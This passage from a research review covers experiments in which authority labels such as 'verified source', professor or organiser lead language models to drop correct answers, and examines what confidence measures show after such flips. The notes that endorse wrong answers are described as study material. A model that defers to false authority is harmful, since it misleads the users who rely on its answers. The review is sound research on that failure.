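The confidence intervals are also wide enough that the percentages may rest on far fewer answers than the total of 220,000 suggests. Ravikiran and Vohra do not print the counts behind their rates. GPT-5.4 answered 46% of the questions correctly at baseline, which would be about 2,300 of 5,000, but its interval for the expert line runs from 12.7% to 22.3%, the width expected from about 240 answers. The other models' intervals are too wide by a similar amount. Even with these wide intervals, the expert and majority rates are well apart for Claude, Gemma and Qwen. For GPT-5.4 the two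 intervals overlap.

### From hedged suggestions to verified sources

Kumar and Chopra used easier questions and found higher rates. They gave models trivia questions with two possible answers and asked for a short sentence instead of a letter. Some prompts began with a note saying that, "according to the verified source", the wrong answer was right. This note flipped 44.7% of correct answers in GPT-5.4, 44.9% in Qwen3.5, 62.9% in Gemma 4, 65.4% in OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-20B, about 83% in both OLMo-2 and OLMo-3.1, and 87.5% in xAI's Grok 4.20.

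Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was the exception, at 0.6%. Kumar and Chopra could read an answer from only 77% of its replies, compared with more than 90% for every other model, so its rate covers a smaller share of its replies. They still think the result is real because the same prompt changed the other seven models' answers.

GPT-5.4's rate here is more than twice the 17.0% that Ravikiran and Vohra found. One likely reason is that there are only two options, so a model that changes its answer can only move to the endorsed one. The labels also differ, as "verified source" suggests that someone has already checked the answer and "subject expert" does not.

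These flip rates compare answers given with a note to answers given without one, so they include the effect of the claim as well as the label. To separate the two, Kumar and Chopra gave the five open-weight models notes of increasing authority, all naming the same wrong answer. The weakest was "One source suggests the answer might be X, not Y". The next was "It is strongly suggested that the answer is X, not Y", and the strongest cited the verified source. In all five models, the weakest note caused the fewest flips and the strongest caused the most, though flips did not always increase with authority for the wordings in between.

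Gemma 4 answered 10% of the questions wrong with no note, about 13% with the hedged note, 21% with the strong suggestion and 67% with the verified source. In one example, Qwen3.5 had to say in which century Louis IV and Louis V were kings of France. It kept its correct answer, the 10th century, after a note that simply stated the answer was the 11th, after the hedged note and after the strong suggestion. It changed its answer only after the verified source.

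This is good evidence that a wrong answer in the prompt is not enough by itself to produce the high flip rates. It is weaker evidence about the effect of the source, because the tone changes too. The weakest note uses "might be" and the strongest uses "is", and the strong suggestion names no source.

### Source, tone and position

In *Position Matters More Than Channel*, Ni (2026) varied the source, tone and position of a note separately. The experiment used one model, Qwen3.5-27B, and 300 MMLU-Pro questions reduced to four options each. The model had answered every question correctly in all seven preliminary tests, which makes lucky guesses unlikely, and it got only 0.9% wrong without a note. The note endorsed the wrong answer that the model was most likely to choose.

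The note came from "another participant", "the session organiser" or a named professor of the question's subject. It was either assertive ("The answer is B") or hedged ("I think the answer is probably B, but I am not sure"). Ni placed it at the end of the system message (the standing instructions before a conversation), at the start of the user's message, or after the options. The table gives the percentage of wrong answers, nearly all of which were the option the note endorsed.

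| Tone and position of the note | Participant | Professor | Organiser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedged, system message | 5.0 | 7.3 | 7.2 |
| Hedged, before the question | 6.1 | 8.0 | 9.3 |
| Hedged, after the options | 6.6 | 13.9 | 12.2 |
| Assertive, system message | 11.6 | 20.1 | 19.9 |
| Assertive, before the question | 12.5 | 23.3 | 29.3 |
| Assertive, after the options | 17.8 | 45.7 | 49.9 |

On average, errors rose by about 10 points when the professor replaced the participant and by about 11 when the organiser did. The two authorities differed by less than 2 points, although the professor has expertise in the subject and the organiser is only in charge of the session. Errors were about 16 points higher with an assertive tone than with a hedged one.

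The averages don't show how much a label's effect varied with the note's wording and position, even in one model on one set of questions. An authority added about 2 points to a hedged note in the system message but 28 to 32 points to an assertive note after the options. Ravikiran and Vohra's lines were assertive and came after the options, where Ni found the largest label effects. Kumar and Chopra's note came before the question, so its position does not explain why their rates were higher.

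Ni also tried adding a persuasive but false argument to the note. Averaged over tone and position, the model then made errors on about 44% of questions when the note came from a participant and about 70% when it came from either authority. For the organiser and participant together, a note without an argument caused the most errors when it came after the options (21.7%, compared with 10.9% in the system message). A note with the argument caused the most errors when it came before the question (67.2%, compared with 40.4% after the options).

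Ni compared authorities with a peer, but every note had a named speaker, so the results do not show how a peer compares with an unattributed claim. When Ni reworded the whole prompt, the organiser added only 4.9 points over the participant, compared with 10.9 for the original wording on the same versions of the questions. Many replies in the reworded test ran out of space before reaching an answer, so the true difference could be anywhere from about −1 to 22 points, depending on how those replies would have ended.

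### Guidelines, patients, friends and governments

A label can also make a claim less persuasive. Linzmayer and Elhadad added a sentence endorsing a wrong option to 8,627 medical questions. Depending on the question, the sentence attributed the answer to an authority ("The clinical guideline states that the correct answer is B"), to the patient ("The patient states that the correct answer is A") or to nobody ("The correct answer is D"). Compared with no added sentence, GPT-5.4 chose the endorsed option 71 points more often when the sentence cited an authority, 53 points more often when it named no source and 4 points more often when it cited the patient.

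The authority label added 18 points compared with the unattributed claim, and the patient label subtracted 49. Most of the 67-point gap between the two labels therefore comes from GPT-5.4 following the claim less often when it was attributed to a patient. The unattributed claim may also be unusually persuasive, because a bare "The correct answer is D" under a list of options looks like an answer key.

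This comparison is less controlled than Ni's because each question appeared with only one kind of source, so the 71 and the 4 come from different questions. The benchmark also paired some kinds of misleading content with patients more often than with authorities. Still, each source appeared with more than 2,600 questions, patients had much less influence in all three models, and the type of content made little difference when the source was the same. So differences between the questions are unlikely to explain most of the gap.

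Bajaj and Tiganj found that, with nine sources, wrong human experts had more influence than other language models on all three tasks. The gap was 23.5 points in multi-step reasoning and 25.2 in moral judgement, both slightly larger than in reading comprehension. Friends and other language models had almost equal influence, within 2 points of each other on every task. This suggests that the models were responding to expertise rather than to whether the source was human. The experiment did not include a group of expert language models, which would have tested this directly.

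Bajaj and Tiganj then had one person and one language model give opposite answers. The tested models changed their baseline answer on only about 7% of the reading questions when the person was an expert and 4% when the person was a friend. Of these changes, 91% were towards the expert's answer in the first case, but only 40% were towards the friend's answer in the second. On the other two tasks, the tested models also preferred experts to language models and language models to friends.

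Organisations can carry authority as well. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, gave 13 open-weight models two tables that disagreed about a fictional person, place or organisation, for example about someone's nationality. The models could not have learned the answer in training, so there was no correct baseline to abandon. Schuster and colleagues instead measured how far the probability of one table's answer moved when they added sources:

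preference = P(answer A | both tables with sources) − P(answer A | both tables without sources)

All 13 models favoured a table with a source over one marked "No source available". When both tables had sources, the models overall ranked governments first and newspapers second, with individual people and social media users below them. Eleven of the 13 models preferred both kinds of institution to both kinds of individual. Newspapers with a larger circulation and social media users with more followers had more influence. A person's academic title, age and gender had only a weak effect.

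Repetition could outweigh the source label. When a social media user's table appeared twice, the models favoured it over a government table that appeared once, even though the second copy added no new source. When a single table's heading instead named two social media users, the models still favoured the government table. If the same is true of lines from simulated peers, some of a large group's influence may come from the repetition of an answer rather than the number of people who hold it.

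### Studies that found little or no effect

Some experiments found that authority made almost no difference. YS (2026), in *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes*, placed 20 copies of a model in simulated group discussions about a policy or social norm. The prompts told 16 of them that they privately opposed it. The authority behind the policy or norm had five levels, from a weak signal from peers to an order from the top. Across eight models, the private opponents went along in public 64% to 94% of the time, and the level of authority had no significant effect.

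This experiment differs from the others in several ways that could hide a label effect. The questions were matters of opinion, such as whether staff should return to the office, so there was no correct answer for an expert or a manager to know. The prompts told opponents that they wanted to fit in and gave them reasons to believe they were in the minority. With that pressure, and with conformity close to 90% or above in half of the models, rank had little room to raise conformity further. Each scenario also had only one level of authority, so comparing levels means comparing different policies. The scoring also counted a neutral statement as conformity. The result is a reasonable guide to role-played group discussions but offers little evidence about factual questions with a single endorsement.

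Two other null results are closer to the main experiments. Ni cites a study of 14 models by Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein (2026), in which a confident tone and an external source had large effects but descriptions of expertise or rank barely mattered. Ni also cites *When Truth Is Overridden*, as do Kumar and Chopra, for the finding that a claim of expertise has little effect by itself.

Models may respond more to the broad type of source than to its exact standing. In Ni's experiment, the gap was about 10 points between a peer and an authority, and almost zero between two authorities. In Schuster and colleagues' study, models clearly favored institutions over individuals, but giving an individual a title made little difference. Seo and colleagues found a strong effect for external sources and a weak one for expertise, which fits the same pattern. However, Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam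 found that wrong endorsements became more persuasive as the endorser's stated expertise rose, so finer differences in rank matter in at least some settings.

Who claims the expertise may also matter. In Kumar and Chopra's experiment, the self-described expert user changed the share of wrong answers by −3.1 points in GPT-5.4 and +0.8 in Grok 4.20, compared with no claim. The verified source raised it by 34.5 and 79.6 points. A study that tested only users' claims about themselves could therefore find no effect in models that defer strongly to outside authorities. This could explain the result of *When Truth Is Overridden*, which is about deference to users, but not for every model, since in Qwen3.5 the user had 85% as much influence as the source.

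Another possible cause of the small label effects in Qu and colleagues' study is that their models could see their own first answer when they answered again. Ravikiran and Vohra, like Kumar and Chopra, compared separate prompts instead. Ni tested the effect of seeing the first answer, using questions that Qwen3.5 answered correctly only some of the time. When the model's first answer had been right, a wrong note from another participant led to errors in 27.6% of cases if the model could not see its first answer, 8.4% if it could, and 1.9% if it could also see its earlier reasoning. Ni did not repeat this test with notes from a professor or an organiser, but a label probably adds less when the model can see its first answer, because seeing it removes most of the note's influence.

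## How an answer can change while confidence stays level or falls

When a model changes its answer, its confidence scores before and after apply to two different answers. Confidence can therefore stay level or fall even though the endorsed option has become much more probable. This can happen whether the model weighs the endorsement as evidence or only complies with it. The worked examples in this section use invented numbers.

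### Confidence in the old answer and in the new one

Suppose the Australian question has only two options, and a model gives Canberra 95% and Sydney 5%. An expert then endorses Sydney, and the model gives Sydney 95% and Canberra 5%. The endorsed-option probability has risen by 90 percentage points. The top-option probability is still 95%, although the top option is now Sydney instead of Canberra. Entropy is also unchanged, since it does not depend on which option has which probability.

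The same applies to stated confidence. If a model reports 9 out of 10 for Canberra and later 9 out of 10 for Sydney, its confidence change is zero. But taken at face value, those numbers mean Sydney has gone from very unlikely to very likely.

Researchers can avoid this problem by measuring confidence in the same option in both rounds. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) measured a model's confidence in the option it chose first, whether or not it kept that option. Qu and colleagues did not follow a single option across rounds.

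### How strong an endorsement must be

The calculation is easiest in log-odds. The odds of an answer with probability p are p/(1 − p), and the log-odds are their natural logarithm. A probability of 80% gives odds of 4 to 1 and log-odds of 1.39. Bayes' rule is the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence. *Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models* (2026) uses the rule's log-odds form, in which each piece of evidence adds a fixed amount to the log-odds, whatever the starting probability.

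Let m be the log-odds of the model's first answer on a two-option question, and let w be the weight that an endorsement adds to the other option. After the endorsement, the log-odds of the endorsed option are

w − m

The model flips if this is above zero, so it flips when w > m. Its confidence in the new answer is higher than its confidence in the old one only if w − m > m, which means

w > 2m

The model initially prefers its old answer by a margin m, and the endorsement shifts its preference toward the new answer by w. If w is between m and 2m, the model changes its answer but is less confident than before. If w is exactly 2m, its confidence stays level, because the endorsement has cancelled the old preference and created an equally strong one for the new answer.

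If a source is right with probability r, and its errors are independent of the model's, its endorsement has a weight of ln(r/(1 − r)). A source that relied on the same information as the model would add less.

Suppose a model assigns a probability of 80% to Canberra, and an independent source that it treats as 90% accurate gives the answer as Sydney. The odds for Canberra are 4 to 1 and the source's odds of being right are 9 to 1, so the new odds are 9 to 4 in favour of Sydney. The model should switch to Sydney with about 69% confidence, 11 points less than before. For its confidence to rise, the source's odds of being right would have to be better than 16 to 1, which means an accuracy above about 94%.

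The table gives both thresholds for other starting points.

| Confidence in the first answer | Source accuracy above which the answer changes | Source accuracy above which confidence rises |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 69.2% |
| 70% | 70% | 84.5% |
| 80% | 80% | 94.1% |
| 90% | 90% | 98.8% |
| 95% | 95% | 99.7% |

A model that starts out very sure of its answer can become more confident by switching only if it believes the source is almost never wrong. If the model starts at 90%, even a source with 98% accuracy would leave it 84% sure of its new answer.

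An ideal reasoner would therefore often change its answer and be less sure of the new answer than it was of the old one. Level or falling confidence after a change does not by itself show that a model merely complied. In the 80% example, the reasoner's confidence in the endorsed option rises from 20% to 69%, but comparing its confidence in its chosen answer before and after the change shows only a fall from 80% to 69%.

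### Four options

With more than two options, the result also depends on the endorsed option's initial probability. Suppose the model gives Canberra 0.70 and Sydney, Melbourne and Perth 0.10 each, and an endorsement multiplies Sydney's weight by 14. The weights become 0.70 for Canberra, 1.40 for Sydney and 0.10 each for Melbourne and Perth. Dividing by their total of 2.30 gives probabilities of about 0.30, 0.61, 0.04 and 0.04.

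The endorsed-option probability rose from 0.10 to 0.61, while the top-option probability fell from 0.70 to 0.61. Entropy barely changed, from 0.940 to 0.937 nats (a nat is the natural-logarithm unit of entropy, about 1.44 bits). A researcher could report a large rise, a modest fall or almost no change in confidence for the same flip, depending on the measure.

If the first answer has probability p and the endorsed option has probability q, confidence rises only when the endorsement multiplies the endorsed option's weight by more than

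[p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − q) / q]

In this example, the answer changes when the factor is above 7, and confidence rises when it is above 21. For a source with accuracy r and evenly spread errors, the factor is 3r/(1 − r), so factors of 7, 14 and 21 correspond to accuracies of 70%, 82% and 87.5%.

Errors are rarely spread so evenly. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (Kawada and Kellis, 2026) gives a more general formula, which divides the source's odds of being right by the chance that it would name this option when wrong. If Sydney accounts for 80% of the source's mistakes, an endorsement from the 82%-accurate source multiplies Sydney's weight by about 6 instead of 14. That is too little to change the answer, so an ideal reasoner would keep Canberra. An expert's endorsement of a common mistake is weaker evidence than the expert's overall accuracy suggests.

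### How closely models follow this arithmetic

Real models can respond to endorsements much as in the four-option example. In *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026) tested small reasoning models from the Qwen, Gemma and SmolLM families on 800 questions each. They sampled 200 to 500 answers to each question without a hint, and the same number with a hint such as "A professor thinks the answer is (X)". On average, a hint added about the same amount to the named option's log-odds whether that option started at 10% or 90%. The probabilities of the other options stayed in roughly the same proportions to each other. The size of the shift varied a lot between questions.

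The professor's hint had the largest effect, and the hints from "my friend" and "my dog" had nearly identical effects. In Qwen and Gemma, the dog's hint added at least 2 to the log-odds on average, which multiplies the odds by more than 7. In the four-option example, a factor of 7.4 would be just enough to change the model's answer from Canberra to Sydney, and its confidence would fall from 70% to 45%.

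Guo and colleagues point out that training could also produce this regular pattern. The pattern therefore does not show that the models treat hints as evidence. If training rewards a model for choosing the hinted option and penalises it for drifting from its original behaviour, the best strategy is to add a constant to that option's log-odds. A model trained to comply in this way could also switch to the hinted answer and become less confident.

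Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Human-like Social Compliance in Large Language Models*, tested something close to the flip condition, w > m, in three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They measured how far the right answer's score exceeded a wrong answer's score without pressure, and how much social pressure raised the wrong answer's score. A straight line on a plot of these two measurements separated flipped answers from kept ones with 73% to 90% accuracy, depending on the model. The line did not match w = m in any model. One likely reason is that the measurements left out changes in the right answer's score, which pressure can also lower.

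The derivation also assumes that the model gives full weight to its original preference. Kawada and Kellis found that, on arithmetic problems, nine models' original preferences kept only 20% to 65% of their strength once someone proposed another answer. If c is the share that remains, the endorsed option's log-odds become w − cm, so the model flips when w > cm and gains confidence when w > (1 + c)m. With c at 0.4, the model that was 80% sure of Canberra would end up 84% sure of Sydney, instead of 69%, after hearing from the 90%-accurate source. Models that discount their own view flip more easily, and their confidence is more likely to rise when they do.

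Guo and colleagues' estimates of the same share were all between 0.9 and 1.1, close to the ideal value of 1. They let models reason first and counted their final answers, while Kawada and Kellis read probabilities directly at the point of answering. The two studies also used different questions and models. These differences could explain why their estimates differ. Two studies could therefore use equally persuasive labels and still get different results on whether confidence rises.

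Models can also give an endorsement too much weight. Kumaran and colleagues asked Google's Gemma 3 12B two-option questions about the latitudes of cities, then told it that another model with a stated accuracy had given the opposite answer. When Gemma could not see its own first answer, it switched half the time at an initial confidence of 77% if the stated accuracy was 50%, 92% if it was 60%, and 96% if it was 70%. An ideal reasoner would switch at 50%, 60% and 70%. Gemma therefore treated advice no better than chance roughly as an ideal reasoner would treat advice with 77% accuracy, although some of the switching came just from asking again.

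Across all stated accuracies, opposing advice lowered Gemma's confidence in its first answer by 2.58 times as much as Bayes' rule would. This overweighting increases w, which makes confidence in the new answer more likely to rise. But a model that defers too much can still end up at the same confidence if it was confident enough in its first answer. Confidence after a flip therefore doesn't show how much weight the model gave the source or whether the source deserved it.

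### Hu and Qu's measurements

In Hu and Qu's study of safety panels, six open-weight models sorted items into two classes, and a claimed senior authority then endorsed the wrong class. Hu and Qu measured the endorsed-option probability, which they call "decision probability", and the top-option probability, which they call "option-level confidence". They calculated both from the probabilities of the two option letters, so neither is the model's stated confidence.

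The table covers items the models had classified correctly before the endorsement. The last two columns give the size of each change on flipped items, without its direction.

| Model | Items that flipped | Average change in endorsed-option probability, all items | Change in endorsed-option probability, flipped items | Change in top-option probability, flipped items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 99.4% | +0.99 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
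| Llama-3.1-8B | 75.8% | +0.63 | 0.72 | 0.21 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 32.7% | +0.35 | 0.84 | 0.15 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 32.5% | +0.32 | 0.93 | 0.07 |
| Mistral-7B | 0% | −0.03 | – | – |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0% | −0.21 | – | – |

Hu and Qu describe the gap between the last two columns as "consistent with response compliance", and add that the experiment does not identify the mechanism. Their description is accurate, but the gap is also what the arithmetic requires. Let q₀ and q₁ be the endorsed option's probabilities before and after a flip. With two options, the top-option probability is 1 − q₀ before the flip and q₁ after it. The two changes are therefore

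- q₁ − q₀ for the endorsed option
- q₁ + q₀ − 1 for the top option

The sizes of the changes in endorsed-option probability and top-option probability can never add up to more than 1. Qwen2.5-7B's endorsed-option probability moved by 0.99, so its top-option probability could move by at most 0.01. The small change in confidence follows from the large change in probability and is not separate evidence of compliance. The sums are also close to 1 in the other three models that flipped, at 0.93, 0.99 and 1.00.

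The size of the shift is more informative. Qwen2.5-7B must have gone from about 99% sure of its old answer to about 99% sure of its new one. An ideal reasoner would need an endorsement with odds of about 9,800 to 1 to move that far, which means a source that is wrong roughly once in 10,000 cases. No human reviewer is that reliable on such judgements. If the probabilities represent the model's beliefs, it gave the authority far too much weight.

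However, raw token probabilities are often too extreme. Kumaran and colleagues had to divide Gemma 3 12B's scores by 3.3 before its confidence roughly matched its accuracy. The same correction would turn Qwen's 99% into about 80%, and the source would then need to be about 94% accurate for confidence to stay level, as in the earlier worked example. Trusting a senior reviewer that much is not absurd. The right correction for Qwen2.5-7B on this task could be quite different, so Hu and Qu's figures are consistent with both compliance and strong trust in the source.

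Probabilities this close to 100% also hide large changes because, as Zhang and Chen note, softmax gives nearly the same probability for a moderate lead and a huge one. If a model had log-odds of 10 for its first answer and 5 for the answer it switched to, its confidence would fall only from 99.995% to 99.3%.

Hu and Qu also asked the models to rate each item's severity from 0 to 10. This rating measures the same thing whichever class the model chooses. In one example with unlabelled peers, Llama changed its verdict from safe to unsafe but still rated the harm at 0, which looks more like compliance than any of the confidence figures do. In another example, with the senior authority, the models that flipped also lowered their severity ratings to 0, which is consistent with a change in their assessment. Each example is a single item, so the two only illustrate what severity ratings could show.

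### Averaging over all answers or only over flips

An average change in confidence also depends on which answers it includes. Suppose a model answers two equally common kinds of two-option question, one with 60% confidence and the other with 90%. A weaker endorsement of the option the model didn't choose multiplies that option's odds by 4, and a stronger one multiplies them by 16. The table shows what an ideal reasoner would do.

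| | Weaker endorsement | Stronger endorsement |
|---|---|---|
| Questions at 60% | Flips, now 73% sure (+13 points) | Flips, now 91% sure (+31 points) |
| Questions at 90% | Keeps its answer, now 69% sure (−21 points) | Flips, now 64% sure (−26 points) |
| Average over all questions | −4 points | +3 points |
| Average over flipped questions | +13 points | +3 points |

Across all questions, average confidence falls with the weaker endorsement and rises with the stronger one. Across only the questions where the model changes its answer, average confidence rises with both, but less with the stronger one. The weaker endorsement changes only answers in which the model had low confidence, and these have the most room to gain confidence. The stronger one also changes answers in which the model had high confidence, which lowers the average gain. A researcher who looked only at changed answers could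 conclude that stronger labels make a model less confident, but the averages differ mainly because the two endorsements change the answers to different sets of questions.

In Hu and Qu's data, too, the average over all eligible items differs greatly from the average over items that flipped, at least for Gemma. Its endorsed-option probability rose by 0.35 over all eligible items but moved by 0.84 on those that flipped. The two figures are the same for Qwen2.5-7B because nearly every item flipped. Qu and colleagues' confidence averages seem to include answers that the models kept, so they are probably closer to the average over all items.

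Tang and Lin found that when an expert disagreed, all five models in their main test changed wrong answers more readily than right ones, so the changed answers were not a random sample. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B changed wrong answers four to six times as often as right ones. If models are also less confident in their wrong answers, many of the changed answers will have started with low confidence.

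A label can affect which answers flip, and this effect can differ between models. *It's Not Always Sycophancy* (2026) compared how often models gave in to a user at three levels of claimed authority and at different levels of uncertainty. In Mistral 3.2 24B and Qwen2.5 32B, more authority raised only the baseline rate of giving in. In GPT-5.4, it changed only how steeply that rate climbed with uncertainty. An expert label in GPT-5.4 would therefore mostly add flips on questions where the model was already unsure, which alone could change the average confidence of its flipped answers.

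## Where a model's stated confidence comes from

Qu and colleagues can use a model's stated confidence, such as "8 out of 10", as a secondary check only if that number depends on something inside the model that an authority label could have changed. Experiments on how models compute the number suggest that it does, but they also give reasons to doubt that it mainly reflects how likely the answer is to be right.

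### When the rating forms

*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways a model could arrive at its stated confidence. The model could work out its confidence only when the prompt asks for it, by going back over the question and answer. Or it could use "cached retrieval", evaluating the answer as soon as it is complete, storing the result and retrieving it on request.

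The experiments mainly used Google's Gemma 3 27B and trivia questions. The prompt contained the question, the model's own earlier answer, a line break, a list of ten confidence classes from "No chance" to "Almost certain", and finally the word "Confidence" and a colon. The model then named a class. Because the model processes text from left to right, its activations at the line break cannot depend on the request for a rating, which comes later. If changing those activations changes the rating, the model must have started to evaluate the answer before the request.

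Kumaran and colleagues tested this in several ways, using the token just after the line break as a control:

- **Steering.** They averaged the activations from 25 answers with very high ratings and 25 with very low ones, and took the difference as a confidence direction. Adding this direction at the line break raised the model's rating, and subtracting it lowered the rating. The effect was largest in layers 21 to 25 of the model's 62. At the final colon, it was largest in layers 30 to 35.
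- **Restoring.** They replaced the answer's tokens with averages from other questions, and the rating fell to the lowest class. Putting back the original activations at the line break alone, in layer 25, recovered 24% of the lost confidence. Doing the same at the control token recovered none.
- **Overwriting.** Replacing the activations at the line break with an average partly disrupted the ratings.
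- **Swapping.** They copied the line break's activations from one question into another. A copy from a low-confidence answer lowered the rating of a high-confidence answer, and the reverse swap raised it. Copies from answers with similar ratings had less effect, so the line break carries information about confidence and not just about the particular answer.

To trace the signal's route, the researchers blocked attention, the mechanism by which one token draws on earlier ones. They used a shorter prompt that asked for a number from 0 to 9. Stopping the line break from drawing on the answer changed about 20% of ratings, mostly when they blocked layers 22 to 28. Stopping the colon from drawing on the line break changed about 21%, mostly in layers 30 to 36. Stopping the colon from drawing on the question and answer changed only about 10%, no more than the control. The signal therefore seems to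 pass from the answer to the line break and then to the colon, where the model produces its rating.

Most of these effects were partial. In the longer prompt, blocking the direct link from the line break to the colon made no difference, probably because the signal could also travel through the instructions in between. Kumaran and colleagues consider cached retrieval the main route but not necessarily the only one. They found similar results in Qwen2.5-7B, one of the four models in Qu and colleagues' study. In Magistral Small, a reasoning model from Mistral AI, the signal also appeared in the reasoning text, and overwriting the line break had no effect.

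The models in Qu and colleagues' study write the answer and the score in one short reply, so the signal may be stored at a different token. But the answer still comes first, so the second score is probably a new evaluation of the second answer, not an adjustment of the first score.

### Stated confidence and token probabilities

The probabilities of the tokens in Gemma's answer explain little of the variation in its confidence ratings. Kumaran and colleagues tested six summaries of those probabilities, including their average and their minimum. Together, the six explained 10% of the variation, and the activations at the line break explained a further 38%. Interventions at the token just before the answer, where the model selects the answer's first word, did not affect the rating.

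The 10% figure looks less extreme given that the ratings themselves are only partly consistent. When Gemma rated the same answers under two versions of the prompt, the ratings correlated at 0.63, so one set explained only about 40% of the variation in the other. A model's score for an answer can therefore change between rounds even if the model gets no new information about that answer.

The two measures can also respond differently to the same message. In a pilot test of Qwen2.5-7B, *Not One Belief* (2026) found that in 172 of 200 cases an answer's probability rose while stated confidence either stayed level (121 cases) or fell (51 cases). The pattern varied by model, and in Microsoft's Phi-4 stated confidence moved in the opposite direction.

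### Correctness and commitment

Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, found that a model's stated confidence predicts whether it will stand by its answer better than it predicts whether the answer is right. If stated confidence estimates the chance that an answer is right, it should also be good at separating right answers from wrong ones. In the experiment, each model answered a question and rated its confidence. In a later prompt, it saw its answer again and chose either to show it to a fictitious user or to abstain by saying "I don't know". The earlier prompts did not mention this choice.

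Gemma 3 27B, Gemma 4 31B, GPT-4o and Alibaba's Qwen3 235B answered questions without reasoning first. The questions came from MMLU-Pro and a multiple-choice version of SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. For each measure of confidence, Kumaran calculated one AUROC for how well it separated right answers from wrong ones and another for how well it separated committed answers from abstentions.

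| Measure | AUROC for correctness | Median advantage in predicting commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Rating in one of ten classes | 0.53 to 0.65 | +0.13 |
| Rating from 0 to 100 | 0.51 to 0.68 | +0.20 |
| Calibrated token probability | 0.62 to 0.80 | +0.02 |

The middle row leaves out Gemma 4 on MMLU-Pro, where nearly every rating was 100. Kumaran also tested four reasoning models (Gemini 3 Flash, Kimi K2, GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3 235B with reasoning turned on) on these benchmarks and two harder ones. These models' ratings predicted commitment better than correctness in 15 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark, with a median advantage of 0.16.

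This advantage could appear even if ratings were genuine estimates of correctness. Suppose a model abstains whenever its rating is below 6. The rating would then predict abstention perfectly, but it would predict correctness only as well as the model can judge its own answers. Kumaran therefore removed the part of each rating that token probability could predict. In the models without reasoning, the remainder still predicted abstention (AUROC about 0.65) but predicted correctness no better than chance (0.49). When Kumaran instead removed the part of token probability that ratings could predict, the remainder still predicted correctness (0.69).

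So part of a model's stated confidence is related to its later decision but not to whether the answer is right. That part could still be a belief about correctness, because a mistaken belief would also guide the model's choice. Kumaran acknowledges that an inaccurate confidence estimate can still be a confidence estimate. The results are stronger evidence that stated confidence is a poor guide to correctness than that it expresses something other than belief.

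Kumaran also found that Gemma 4's activations just after the answer, before any mention of abstaining, predicted whether the model would later abstain (AUROC 0.94) much better than whether the answer was correct (AUROC 0.66). Kumaran then tested whether changing a confidence signal in the activations could affect the choice. To isolate this signal, Kumaran took the average difference in activations between 100 answers with high ratings and 100 with low ones, and removed the part it shared with a similar direction for token probability. Shifting the activations towards low confidence while the model chose whether to abstain raised the abstention rate above its usual 15%. Shifting them towards high confidence had a smaller effect, perhaps because the rate was already low.

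The direction specific to token probability also changed how often the model abstained, so stated confidence is not the only thing that influences commitment. Still, the test shows that the link between ratings and commitment is more than a correlation, at least in Gemma 4.

### What this implies after a switch

Suppose a model answers Canberra with a score of 8, then switches to Sydney after a team leader endorses it, again with a score of 8. If the score estimates correctness, the model now gives Sydney the same chance of being right that it gave Canberra. If it reflects readiness to commit, the model is as ready to give a user Sydney as it was to give Canberra.

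A model that had only complied could also be ready to answer "Sydney", because the prompt contains an instruction-like cue favouring that answer. An unchanged score would therefore fit both compliance and evidential updating. Even a rise to 9 could mean that the leader's title made the model more likely to commit to Sydney, without making Sydney seem more likely to be correct. A fall could mean that the model was less likely to keep the answer it had just given.

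An authority label could affect a model's stated confidence by changing how the model evaluates its new answer or how it turns that evaluation into a number. This is an inference from other tasks, because neither Kumaran's study nor the one on cached retrieval included endorsements. Kumaran and colleagues raise the same question about prompts that tell a model to respond "confidently" or "uncertainly", but did not test such prompts. Copying stored activations from a labelled prompt into an unlabelled one could help separate the two effects.

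### How the request changes the number

Different ways of asking can produce different confidence scores for the same answer. In Kumaran's study, the models without reasoning rated their confidence in the same answers both in ten classes and from 0 to 100. The rank correlation between the two ratings ranged from 0.03 to 0.51, where 1 would mean that they put the answers in the same order. Two studies could therefore get different results for confidence after a model changes its answer only because they used different scales.

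A model's stated confidence also depends on how the answer is worded. Kim and Kang gave five models an answer and had them write only the probability that it was correct. On trivia questions with several accepted spellings, switching from one correct form to another raised average confidence by 11.4 percentage points. Across all their datasets, a correct answer received only 5.6 points more than a plausible wrong answer to the same question. The two received equal confidence in 46% of pairs, and the wrong answer received more in 22%. Models gave low confidence, 18% on average, to answers that clearly didn't fit the question.

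Multiple-choice studies largely avoid the spelling problem because the options are the same in every condition, but the small gap between right and wrong answers still matters. That gap of 5.6 percentage points is about half a point on Qu and colleagues' scale. A harmful flip replaces a right answer with a wrong one, so the score could fall by about half a point for that reason alone. Qu and colleagues report average falls of about this size for initially correct answers.

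Kim and Kang found that the instruction in the prompt affected token probabilities much more than the exact place where the answer began. Changing the context reversed whether stated confidence or token probability was better calibrated in 8 of 20 combinations of model and dataset. The effect was much smaller in most models when they chose an option letter, so it probably matters less for studies of authority labels that use multiple-choice questions.

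### Scores that start near the top

Small models often report almost complete confidence whether they are right or wrong. In *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3–9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, Cacioli (2026) asked seven models 524 trivia questions and had them state their confidence as a percentage. The seven included all four models that Qu and colleagues tested. On average, 91.7% of ratings were 95% or higher, and the figure was at least 72% for every model. Gemma-2-9B never gave a rating below 50%.

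Confidence ratings near the maximum can hide information that the model has about which of its answers are right. Cacioli (2026) found in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* that 97.7% of the ratings from Gemma 3 4B were near the maximum, and that they barely separated right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.55. On the same questions, the entropy of the model's first token gave an AUROC of 0.70, and a simple classifier trained on the model's activations reached up to 0.84. After further training on how often the model answered each question correctly in ten attempts, only 49.8% of its ratings were near the maximum, and their AUROC rose to 0.77. An earlier version of the training had failed because it included almost no examples of low confidence.

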